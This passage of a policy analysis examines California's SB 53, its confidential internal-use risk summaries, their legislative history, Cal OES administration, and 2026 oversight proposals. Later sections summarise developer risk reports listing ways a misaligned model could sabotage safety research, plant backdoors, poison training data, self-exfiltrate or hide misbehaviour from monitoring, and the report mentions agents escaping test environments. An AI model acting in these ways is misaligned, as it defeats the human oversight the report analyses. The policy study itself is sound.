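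The Department of Finance can get access in a similar way when it audits another agency. Public.Law's *Government Code section 13293.1* provides that a confidentiality law blocks such an audit only if it specifically refers to the department's audit powers and excludes them. SB 53 contains no such exclusion. But the department's auditors would have to follow the same limits on releasing a summary as Cal OES staff.

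### Legislative subpoenas and court orders

The Legislature can compel people to testify, but it is uncertain whether it could compel Cal OES to hand over a summary. Under *Government Code section 9401* (Public.Law), the President of the Senate, the Speaker of the Assembly or a committee chair may issue a subpoena, though a chair needs permission from the Rules Committee of their house. The section provides for "the attendance of any witness" and doesn't mention documents.

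As part of ordinary oversight, a legislative committee could ask the director of Cal OES how many summaries had arrived and what the office did with them. The California State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight Handbook* (2017) calls it the Legislature's "constitutional role" to monitor state agencies as they implement new laws. If the committee asked for the summaries' contents, the director could cite the need-to-know rule. Members might answer that overseeing the law gives them a specific need, but a committee can't use a subpoena to override a statute, and the dispute could end up in court.

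The committee could instead question the developer's executives, whom the need-to-know rule does not restrict. They would probably invoke trade secrecy. Bloomberg Government's *States Turning Up Investigative Heat When Congress Falls Flat* explains that evidentiary privileges apply in California's legislative hearings and that the Evidence Code protects trade secrets. It also says that either house may direct its sergeant-at-arms to arrest a witness who simply refuses to comply.

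Cal OES would have another reason to be careful about giving legislators a copy. *The People's Business*, the League of California Cities' guide to public records law, points out that the Public Records Act does not apply to the Legislature, which has its own Legislative Open Records Act. SB 53 exempts the summaries only from the Public Records Act, so a summary in a committee's files might lose that exemption and depend on whatever protection the Legislature's own law offers.

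The summaries' exemption from public records requests doesn't by itself stop a judge from ordering their disclosure in a lawsuit. The Government Code section on waiver lists discovery and other legal proceedings among the disclosures that leave an exemption intact, which implies that exempt records can reach courts. If an escaped model caused damage and the victims sued the developer, they could ask either the company or Cal OES for the relevant summary, though it would be easier to get from the company. A judge who thought the document relevant would still have to consider trade secrets and could restrict who saw it.

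### Voluntary release, leaks and waiver

A public records exemption usually lets an agency withhold a document but doesn't require it to. In *CBS, Inc. v. Block* (1986), the California Supreme Court called the Public Records Act's listed exemptions "permissive, not mandatory" and held that an agency may override them when a "dominating public interest" favours disclosure (vLex). Under section 7921.500 of the California Government Code, certain listed exemptions don't prevent an agency from opening its administrative records "unless disclosure is otherwise prohibited by law" (FindLaw).

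SB 53's exemption is not on that list. The California Legislature's *CA AB473* (2021), which reorganised the Public Records Act, carried the list over from an older section, and SB 53 came four years later in a different code. A court might apply the same principle by analogy, since the Legislature wrote only that the summaries "are exempt". Even then, the need-to-know rule would be a separate obstacle. A journalist is not "personnel", so publishing a whole summary would almost certainly breach Cal OES's duty to limit access. The Public Records Act exemption alone might have let Cal OES choose whether to release the summaries, but the two provisions together probably do not.

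A developer that learned of a planned release could try to stop it in court. In *Marken*, a 2012 case (reproduced on FindLaw), a California appeal court allowed the subject of some school district records to sue to prevent their release. The court reasoned that without such suits, nobody could challenge an agency's decision to disclose records that the law required it to keep confidential. That argument would suit a developer well, but the developer might not find out in time, because SB 53 does not require Cal OES to warn it before releasing or sharing its summary.

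If Cal OES deliberately gave a summary to one member of the public, it might lose the right to refuse everyone else. The waiver section of the California Public Records Act covers named exemptions and "other similar provisions of law", and SB 53's exemption is probably similar enough. An accidental disclosure wouldn't waive the exemption. In *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles*, the city had mistakenly given a litigant privileged documents, and the California Supreme Court held that only an intentional disclosure waives an exemption. A leak by an employee acting without authority probably wouldn't waive it either, because the section applies to employees only when they act within the scope of their jobs.

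SB 53's confidentiality requirement applies to the state, not the developer, so the developer can publish its own summary at any time unless another law or a contract forbids it.

The public may also have a right to some records related to the summaries. Subdivision (f) exempts "a report of assessments", and a company's letter telling Cal OES that it will file every four months is not obviously such a report. The state constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, as the *Marken* court noted. Cal OES would normally have 10 days to decide on a request for such a letter, or up to 24 in unusual circumstances. It could still refuse under a general exemption if it showed that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure, which might be difficult for a letter containing only dates. These letters would identify companies that consider themselves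 covered by the law and have chosen their own schedule, but companies on the default three-month schedule have no reason to send one.

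## How a public duty became a confidential one

For about two months in 2025, drafts of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replaced that requirement with confidential summaries in amendments on 5 September, eight days before the bill passed the Legislature. Neither the hearing on those amendments nor the letters the committee reprinted show who asked for the change.

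### The working group's advice

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that would have imposed safety duties and outside audits on developers. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill, but Wiener based SB 53's transparency rules on it.

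The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the group's warning that capable systems may learn to deceive and to get around the mechanisms meant to keep them safe. The group therefore called oversight "critical for external outputs as well as internal testing and safety controls", and added that policies on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies.

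That passage does not settle who should read a company's findings. Elsewhere the group argued for giving "policymakers and external experts" access to companies' internal risk research, and cited the tobacco industry as a warning. It thought companies could publish general details about risks without undermining security, but it wanted details of specific vulnerabilities disclosed carefully, with advance notice to whoever could fix them. This advice is compatible with publishing redacted assessments, and perhaps also with a confidential channel for the most sensitive parts.

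### The July version

SB 53 had previously dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. On 8 July Wiener added the transparency rules. Under these rules, a large developer had to post every assessment it made of the catastrophic risk from its internal AI use prominently on its own website. The developer chose the schedule but had to state it in days in its published safety protocol, so anyone could have noticed a late report. The protocol later became the frontier AI framework.

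Developers could redact these assessments on much the same terms as the law now sets for public documents. Wiener evidently thought at the time that this was enough protection. In a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced that companies would publish their risk evaluations in redacted form "to protect intellectual property".

The committee's staff defended the internal-use duty in the July analysis, writing that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment and that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public" prepare for them. Wiener then agreed to committee amendments that made the bill stricter. Developers would also have to publish assessments of dangerous capabilities arising from internal use, and from 2030 an independent auditor would check every year whether each company followed its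 own protocol.

### The September version

On 2 September, the bill still sent incident reports to the Attorney General, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor. Three days later, Wiener's amendments directed those reports and the new internal-use summaries to Cal OES.

| | 8 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Anyone | Cal OES personnel with a specific need to know |
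| Document | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of any such assessment |
| Schedule | Set by the developer, in days, and published in its protocol | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule communicated to Cal OES in writing |
| Redaction | Allowed on listed grounds, with an explanation | No redaction clause, because the developer does not publish the summary |
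| Recipient | The developer's website; incident reports to the Attorney General | Cal OES, which also receives incident reports |

The amendments reduced the document as well as its audience. Under the July version of the bill, the public would have received the assessment itself, with any redactions, whereas the state now gets a summary. A worry about leaks from Cal OES would explain this change better than a worry about what the public might learn. A thief can learn less from a summary, but a channel that was already closed to the public should have made it easier to ask for the full assessment.

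The schedule became stricter in one respect. The July version set no default interval and did not require the interval to be reasonable, so a developer might have chosen to report once a year. But the developer would have had to defend that choice publicly, which it no longer has to do.

The Attorney General also lost an easy way to spot violations. Under the July version, the state's lawyers could have read every assessment on the companies' websites. Doubt about the lawyers' access to the assessments arose only in September.

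The risks that an assessment had to address also changed. In July a catastrophic risk could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the relevant capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack. By September the harm had to come from a single incident, and a cyberattack counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. If the harm was large enough, the July definition would have covered a cyberattack in which an employee directed the model, as well as sabotage that built up over months. Lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50, however, broadened the definition.

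### Who asked for the change

The clearest official account is the 11 September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It lists 13 ways Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", the last of which is the move to confidential summaries. The committee did not say which opponents each change was meant to address, so the list does not show that anyone had objected to this duty.

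The opponents' letters from July don't show it either. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained about the safety protocol, the transparency reports and the narrow grounds for redaction, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made similar complaints. None of them mentioned the duty to publish internal-use assessments in the letters that the committee reprinted. The letter from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, praised the requirement that safety protocols cover internal use but also did not mention publishing the assessments.

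The committee heard the bill again on 11 September because Wiener had amended it heavily on the Assembly floor. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told members that companies would send their assessments confidentially to Cal OES "instead of reporting those regular risk assessments publicly". He gave no reason, and nobody asked for one. Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, attributed the final amendments as a whole to negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

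Wiener came closest to giving a reason for the confidentiality when the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked how legislators could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. He replied that it had built-in protections, such as allowing companies to redact trade secrets and to report on "internal non-deployed models" confidentially. This suggests he saw confidentiality partly as a commercial protection. His wording also gives some support to companies that read the duty as covering only unreleased models, although the bill contains no such limit.

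Reporters also could not find out who wanted which changes. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the Public Press asked who had made individual edits and why, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions".

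It is also unclear why Cal OES replaced the Attorney General as the recipient of incident reports. In July the committee had asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. Cost may also have mattered. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the Attorney General's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill, an expense it could not absorb. Either concern could have been a reason to choose an emergency agency, but neither made it necessary to keep the internal-use assessments secret.

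The final amendments appeared in print late in the week before the hearing, and the committee cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day, and the Senate the day after that.

### The Legislature's stated reason

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify laws that limit public access to government records. The Legislature did so in section 6 of SB 53, reasoning that disclosure could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident.

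The Legislature seems to have taken this reason from the committee's proposed July text and extended it to the summaries of internal-use assessments. The July text applied the same finding to incident reports, auditors' summaries and employees' reports. It left out internal-use assessments because developers would have published them under that version.

The reason Section 6 gives for confidentiality fits incident reports better than routine summaries. If a company has just lost control of a model, publicity could interfere with the response, but a quarterly assessment usually doesn't concern an incident. The danger to public safety is more plausible, since a summary might describe a weakness that an attacker could use, but the July version already let developers redact such details. Section 6 therefore makes a good case for withholding parts of some summaries, but a weaker case for withholding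 every summary in full.

### The case for secrecy

In July, the trade groups argued against detailed disclosure mainly on security grounds. They compared publishing a company's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera positions and guard routines online. They were objecting to the safety protocol, but the comparison also applies to an assessment that explains how an AI agent might evade the company's monitoring.

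Redaction would remove the most obvious dangers, but the Chamber of Progress argued that merely describing what a company had redacted, and why, could expose its strategies or vulnerabilities. This objection seems most serious for unreleased models. Competitors could learn from a published assessment that a model existed and roughly what it could do, and a company that redacted all of that might have little left to publish. Commercial secrecy is therefore a stronger reason to keep an assessment confidential when the model is unreleased than when it is already on sale, but the law treats both cases alike.

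Candour is another possible reason, though nobody argued for it at the September hearing or in the reprinted letters. A company that has to publish any assessment it makes has an incentive to make fewer assessments, or to write them blandly. Confidentiality weakens that incentive but does not remove it, because the Attorney General can still sue over a false summary and a court might order its disclosure. There is no public evidence that companies write more frankly for Cal OES than they would for their own websites.

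Confidentiality did not satisfy the trade groups. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called quarterly reporting unnecessary. They warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get the summaries from Cal OES, and that the requirements could make people less safe without "ironclad safeguards". Their concern about security is reasonable, since the agency would hold sensitive documents from several leading developers in one place. But they claimed that the working group had warned against this level of disclosure, and the passage they quoted doesn't support that claim. In it, the working group discussed the publication of specific vulnerabilities and accepted that companies can safely publish general details of risks.

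### The case for publication

The working group thought publicity would change how companies behave. If companies disclosed their risk assessments and outsiders verified them, a company with weak practices would stand out and attract scrutiny. The group expected this to produce a "race to the top" in safety. The July committee analysis quoted this argument in support of audits, but the argument applies equally to published assessments of internal use.

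Comparing companies would have been harder than this suggests. The committee complained that the safety documents companies publish with their models vary widely in detail and depth, which can make some models look safer than others when they are not. The July version set no standard format for internal-use assessments, so they would probably have varied in the same way. Outsiders also can't test a model they have no access to.

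Outside readers could still have checked whether a company reported on time, whether its evidence supported its conclusions, and whether its account matched what it published when it later released the model. Cal OES can now make some of these checks but is not required to. The September amendments also removed the independent audits, so the bill lost both ways that people outside the company and the state might have tested a company's claims.

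The July version relied on publication alone, so the state would have seen only the redacted assessment, with no special right to the rest. A confidential summary can include what a company would have redacted, although SB 53 does not require this.

SB 1047 would have given redacted records to both the public and the Attorney General, and let the Attorney General request the full versions. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in September 2025, would also have let state officials see most of what companies redacted from their published safety plans. California could have similarly combined a redacted public assessment with a fuller confidential one, but neither the July nor the September version of SB 53 did so.

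## How the state runs the channel

The September amendments gave Cal OES two new jobs, receiving incident reports and internal-use summaries, a few days before the Legislature voted on SB 53. The bill's fiscal analysis did not include their cost to the office. The public record since then consists mainly of two state web pages and some budget papers, which cover how a summary reaches Cal OES more fully than what happens to it afterwards.

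### The portal

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page has a link and a QR code for a secure online portal. Developers use the portal to submit reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of internal-use assessments, and members of the public use it to report incidents.

Cal OES quotes the clause on summaries in full but does not explain its undefined terms. The page has no template, list of topics, minimum length or example of a "reasonable" alternative to filing every three months. Developers may find more specific questions in the portal. Cal OES calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' voluntary reports have been inconsistent or insufficient. But its public instructions don't standardise the summaries, so two companies could follow them and send documents that are hard to compare.

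The Cal OES page helps clarify whether a developer may withhold an assessment that found little risk. On it, the agency invites summaries of assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", the broader of the two phrases in SB 53. The page can't settle what the statute means, but it shows how the agency that receives the summaries describes the duty.

One portal for both kinds of document is convenient, but Cal OES has to keep them separate from the moment they arrive because the law restricts access to the summaries more tightly.

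### The Department of Technology's form

The California Department of Technology runs a separate web form for comments on who should count as a frontier developer. It directs anyone filing an incident report or a summary to Cal-CSIC. The department planned to review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, and that deadline passed before the public learned of the AI ag
escapes that led to the governor's September order.

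Unlike the portal, which is confidential, the form is public. The department may publish every response with the sender's name, and it tells people not to include confidential or proprietary information. Developers often keep secret how much computing power they used in training, so a developer that wanted to show the threshold was in the wrong place could not use its own unpublished numbers.

The department's recommendations could still make the summaries easier to monitor. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a company or model is covered. A definition that outsiders could check would show them which companies should be filing, which they now partly have to guess.

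### Money and staff

Newsom's proposed budget for 2026–27 included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The California Assembly Budget Committee (2026) listed a smaller request from the Department of Technology. The table lists both, along with the Department of Justice's request and one that Cal OES made under AB 979, which requires Cal-CSIC to write an AI cybersecurity playbook.

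| Agency | Law | Positions requested | Money requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 a year |
| Department of Justice | SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year |
| Department of Technology | SB 53 | 1 manager | $360,000 once, for temporary staff or consultants |
| Cal OES | AB 979 | 2 | $717,000 in the first year, then $463,000 in the second |

These are requests, and the final budget may have differed. In March, the Senate committee's staff recommended putting off a decision on the Cal OES and Department of Justice requests. In April, the Assembly committee listed the Department of Technology's request among items it did not plan to discuss.

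The Senate committee's staff found the Cal OES requests roughly in line with earlier estimates, except for the SB 53 request. The administration explained that late amendments had kept the office's costs out of the bill's analysis. Legislators therefore chose Cal OES to receive the summaries before they had an official cost figure.

The Department of Justice's request, by contrast, hardly changed. The department had expected to need eight staff when the bill still sent incident reports to the Attorney General, and it still asked for eight after the Legislature moved those reports to Cal OES. The number may be justified, because the department still has to enforce the law and handle disclosures from employees.

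Two positions are a very small share of the 1,914 proposed for Cal OES. The same proposed budget included three positions and $668,000 for the agency to help local governments plan for evacuating pets.

Developers' duties began in January 2026, midway through California's financial year, which starts on 1 July, so Cal OES presumably had to handle the first filings with the staff and money it already had.

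Two people could probably read all the summaries. If five companies each filed a 50-page summary every three months, Cal OES would receive 20 summaries a year, or 1,000 pages. But the same two people may also have to handle incident reports, and the number of reports is unpredictable because anyone can send one.

Judging the summaries takes technical knowledge. If a company reports that its monitoring system would catch an AI agent trying to sabotage a training run, a reader would need to know how researchers test such systems and how those tests fail. The reader would also want to question the company, but SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES a right to answers. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee described the two positions as being for setting up the two reporting mechanisms, and its description doesn't mention analysis or technical expertise. The funding was to continue every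 year, so the staff would presumably have work to do after the portal was built.

Cal OES was more explicit about expertise when it estimated the cost of AB 979. The California Legislature's (2025) fiscal analysis of that bill included two limited-term staff "with the technical AI expertise to develop the playbook". The Department of Technology also planned to place a temporary worker with Cal-CSIC by September 2026 for the same project. Any of these people could in principle help with a summary if Cal OES decided they had a specific need to know, but their posts are temporary.

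Cal OES has hired at least one person who has studied SB 53 in detail. Michael Chen co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of the law while at the University of Oxford and has since joined the office. His hiring suggests that Cal OES is gaining expertise in AI policy, but it does not show whether he reads the summaries or how many colleagues he has.

### What Cal OES has disclosed about the filings

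Cal OES does not say on its page how many summaries it has received, who sent them or what its staff do with them, and SB 53 does not require it to. This information does not seem to be public anywhere else.

Even a count of the summaries received would be useful. By mid-November 2026, a developer that had filed every three months since the law took effect would have sent three summaries, around the beginning of April, July and October, so five such developers would have sent 15. A total of 14 or 15 would suggest that most of the likely filers were following the default schedule, while a total of four would mean that several were not. The count alone could not show whether those developers had a lawful reason for departing from the schedule, but it would prompt legislators to ask.

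Cal OES could probably publish a count of filings without breaking the need-to-know rule, which limits access to the reports themselves. A list of filers would be more sensitive, because a company might not want to confirm that it has trained a model above the compute threshold. Cal OES could also describe its own procedure without revealing anything a company wrote. For example, it could say whether a technical specialist reads each summary and whether anyone compares it with the previous one.

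### Carnegie's study of the law in practice

The Carnegie study, *Trust but Verify*, is the most substantial outside work on how California should implement SB 53. In their summary, Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors describe the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are supposed to verify their claims.

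The internal-use summaries fit the first half of this description better than the second, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no way to check a summary against what happens inside the company.

Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test AI systems and check developers' claims. They also want the state to get enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for recursive self-improvement, which they describe as AI fully automating AI research and development. The summaries are directly relevant to this last concern because a company that automates its research does so with models it runs internally.

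Some of the study's contributors have since joined companies that probably have to file. Cuéllar, who also co-led the governor's 2025 working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Both did their work on the study before they moved, so their new jobs don't discredit it. The moves illustrate the state's staffing problem, since the companies and the state recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

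### The September order

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from their testing environments. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the order told the Government Operations Agency, which oversees several state departments, to speed up two recent laws on AI auditing. It also told the agency to convene experts and, in consultation with Cal OES, recommend further changes to state law within two months.

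CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes one of the two auditing laws, Senate Bill 813, as a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other, Assembly Bill 1405, as a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. These laws could give California a supply of qualified auditors. They do not appear to require a developer to let an auditor check an internal-use summary, since the order asked the experts to recommend verification requirements as a possible change in the law.

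The order also directed the agency to consider requiring independent verification of frameworks, transparency reports and the "risk assessments that frontier AI companies are required to file under state law". The last phrase probably includes the internal-use summaries, since they are the only routine risk documents that SB 53 requires developers to file with the state. But developers file only a summary and keep the assessment itself. An auditor who saw only the summary could check that it was clear and consistent, but to check its accuracy would also need the assessment and some access to the models and the people who use them.

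The need-to-know rule would not prevent such an audit, because the developer could share its own copy of the summary with the auditor. Another item in the order would have made access even easier by having companies host an independent verification organisation on their premises for regular audits and evaluations. Auditors there could see how staff use a model between quarterly filings.

### The November recommendations

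The Governor released the Government Operations Agency's recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. They drew on advice from four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. None of the three headline recommendations in his announcement mentions the internal-use summaries, but several of the proposals would affect what the state knows about internal use or can do about it.

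| Subject | Law in November 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets a minimum for all developers |
| Checking developers' claims | No mandatory outside check of a summary | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
| AI that automates AI research | No specific duty to disclose its scale | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state may cap it |
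| Dangerous models | No power for the state to order an immediate shutdown | The state may order one in an emergency |
| Whistleblowers | SB 53 protects certain employees | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |

The testing proposal would probably change the state's position most. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, reports that licensed auditors would have sufficient access to the models and would give state regulators unredacted findings. At present, Cal OES learns from a summary only what the developer chose to write. An auditor's report would give the agency a second account of the same models, from someone who had tested them.

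The wording leaves a possible gap. The governor's list of stages runs from training to deployment, and SB 53's definition of deployment does not include internal use. If a new law used that definition without mentioning internal use, a company could argue that a finished model kept for its own research was no longer in development and not yet deployed. The phrase "all stages" suggests that the experts wanted no such gap, and legislators could close it by mentioning internal use explicitly.

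Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise the companies that hire them. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they will be invited back, CalMatters reported. To address this, the recommendations would let the state revoke an auditor's licence for lack of independence. They also suggest that state officials might assign auditors so that companies could not choose their own.

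The proposed disclosure of computing power would give the state its first measurement of internal use. A developer can now write in a summary that its models "assist" with research without saying whether they do so occasionally or constantly. The amount of computing power it uses to automate that research would be harder to describe vaguely, and a sharp rise from one quarter to the next would give Cal OES reason to look more closely. The figure alone would not measure risk, because a company might use a great deal of computing power on a well-monitored system and less on one that could alter its own safety tests.

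The state would also need a figure of this kind to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. That limit would be hard to define because people and models share the work, and a company could keep an employee in the process who approved whatever the model proposed.

Officials could use the shutdown power when they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. None of these conditions requires that customers have access to the model, so the power would presumably reach models in training or internal use.

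A quarterly summary would rarely supply evidence that a threat was imminent, because it could be three months out of date. That evidence would more likely come from an incident report or a call from an auditor. But Cal OES could learn beforehand from the summaries which models a company was running internally and what those models could access, which would help officials decide what to shut down. UA.News adds that Cal OES would have to investigate after each shutdown and update its safety guidance. The two positions in the 2026–27 budget request were not meant for this work.

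### From recommendation to law

The November recommendations are not binding, and most of them need legislation. The September order binds the state agencies it directs but cannot impose new duties on developers. The governor's announcement therefore did not change SB 53's clause on internal-use summaries, which still applied.

When Newsom issued the order, he had recently suggested a special legislative session, and CalMatters noted that the experts' deadline of 16 November would have left time for one. Two days after the announcement, legislators had not yet acted on the recommendations, but they could propose new bills once they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation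 when he takes over.

A bill passed in California's regular 2027 session might not change the summaries until 1 January 2028, when it would normally take effect unless two thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. Without that vote, developers on the default schedule would each send at least four more summaries under the present rules, and Cal OES would have to judge them with whatever staff and expertise it had by then.

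## What developers publish about their internal use

The companies that probably file with Cal OES also publish information about their internal AI use. SB 53 requires some of this, mainly the frontier AI framework, and companies can volunteer more. Anthropic does so in its risk reports. In the August 2026 report, it described models that customers can't buy, how much of its internal AI traffic it monitors, and several failures of its controls.

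### The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, nearly five months after the law took effect. OpenAI wrote it for both SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and described its existing Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The Preparedness Framework may have served as OpenAI's SB 53 framework until the new one was announced.

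The table compares what the two companies said in announcing these documents.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI sabotage; loss of control | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Other subjects named | Tiers for evaluating capabilities, mitigations, protection of model weights, response to incidents | Model reporting, security, response to incidents, advice from outside experts, updates to the framework |
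| Company policy that continues alongside | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |

Anthropic names sabotage as a separate risk, and OpenAI does not. This difference matters for internal use because a model can sabotage a company's work without escaping, for example by quietly skewing a safety test. OpenAI may count this as loss of control, but a definition limited to escapes would miss it. Only OpenAI names harmful manipulation, presumably because of the European code. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include that harm, so a study of whether OpenAI's internal models manipulate staff would not by itself oblige the company to send Cal OES a summary.

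Neither company said in its announcement what triggers an assessment of internal use, who approves extensive internal use, or how often it files with Cal OES. Their frameworks must cover reviews before extensive internal use, but the companies can keep the filing schedule private.

### Two definitions of catastrophic risk

Anthropic keeps its legal compliance separate from its voluntary policy, and "catastrophic risk" has a different meaning in each. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". According to a footnote, Anthropic addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

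SB 53's thresholds are far lower than those in Anthropic's voluntary policy. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property would exceed them without threatening humanity or destabilising the world. Anthropic writes its risk reports under the voluntary policy, so when it calls a risk "low" there, it may be assessing a different risk from the one SB 53 covers. It could tell the public that the risk of a global catastrophe is low and tell Cal OES that the risk of a billion-dollar incident is higher, without contradicting itself.

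The gap is widest for cyberattacks. Anthropic's compliance framework covers them, but its voluntary policy sets no threshold for them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, points out that cyber offence therefore has no chapter or formal rating, even though it caused more of the changes since the previous edition than anything else. Zvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, also calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. If Anthropic assessed whether its internal models might carry out a large cyberattack unsupervised, it owed Cal OES a summary of that assessment. The public report contains no equivalent rating.

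### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's policy has included risk reports since its third version took effect on 24 February 2026. The company uses them to explain how its models' capabilities, the ways the models might cause harm, and its precautions relate to one another, and to judge the overall risk. One danger the reports address is a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting, which Anthropic expects to arise mostly inside major AI companies in the near term.

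Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 186-page report covers Claude Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview, and two models that Anthropic had not released. Model 1 resembles the Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even internally. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

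Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2, which it had not deployed. Without the voluntary report, Cal OES might have been the only outside body told about the model's risks, assuming the model was above the compute threshold and Anthropic had assessed it.

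Model 2's lead depended on the measure. Zvi reports that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Zvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work, or held it back because it was dangerous or would help competitors. A state official who judged internal models by general benchmarks could underestimate one that was unusually good at AI research.

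### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

In the chapter on misalignment, Anthropic lists eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Six of them mainly concern the company's own work:

- holding back effort on safety research;
- deliberately undermining particular safety research;
- planting backdoors in code that would help a later misaligned model;
- poisoning the training data of later models;
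- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own;
- running without authorisation inside the company for a long time.

The other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after its precautions. It divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, severe misalignment that it has missed and that shows up across many situations, and severe misalignment that it has missed and that appears only in particular situations. For each kind,

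risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm the company fails to prevent.

Adding the three results gives the total. Zvi accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it helps, because he knows of no way to measure the terms. Anthropic argues in words that enough of the terms are small, rather than calculating a number.

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence that the company would notice. In evaluations, the models were poor at working through a problem without writing down their reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. Anthropic infers that it would probably have seen signs if its models were severely misaligned in many situations. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in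 rare circumstances.

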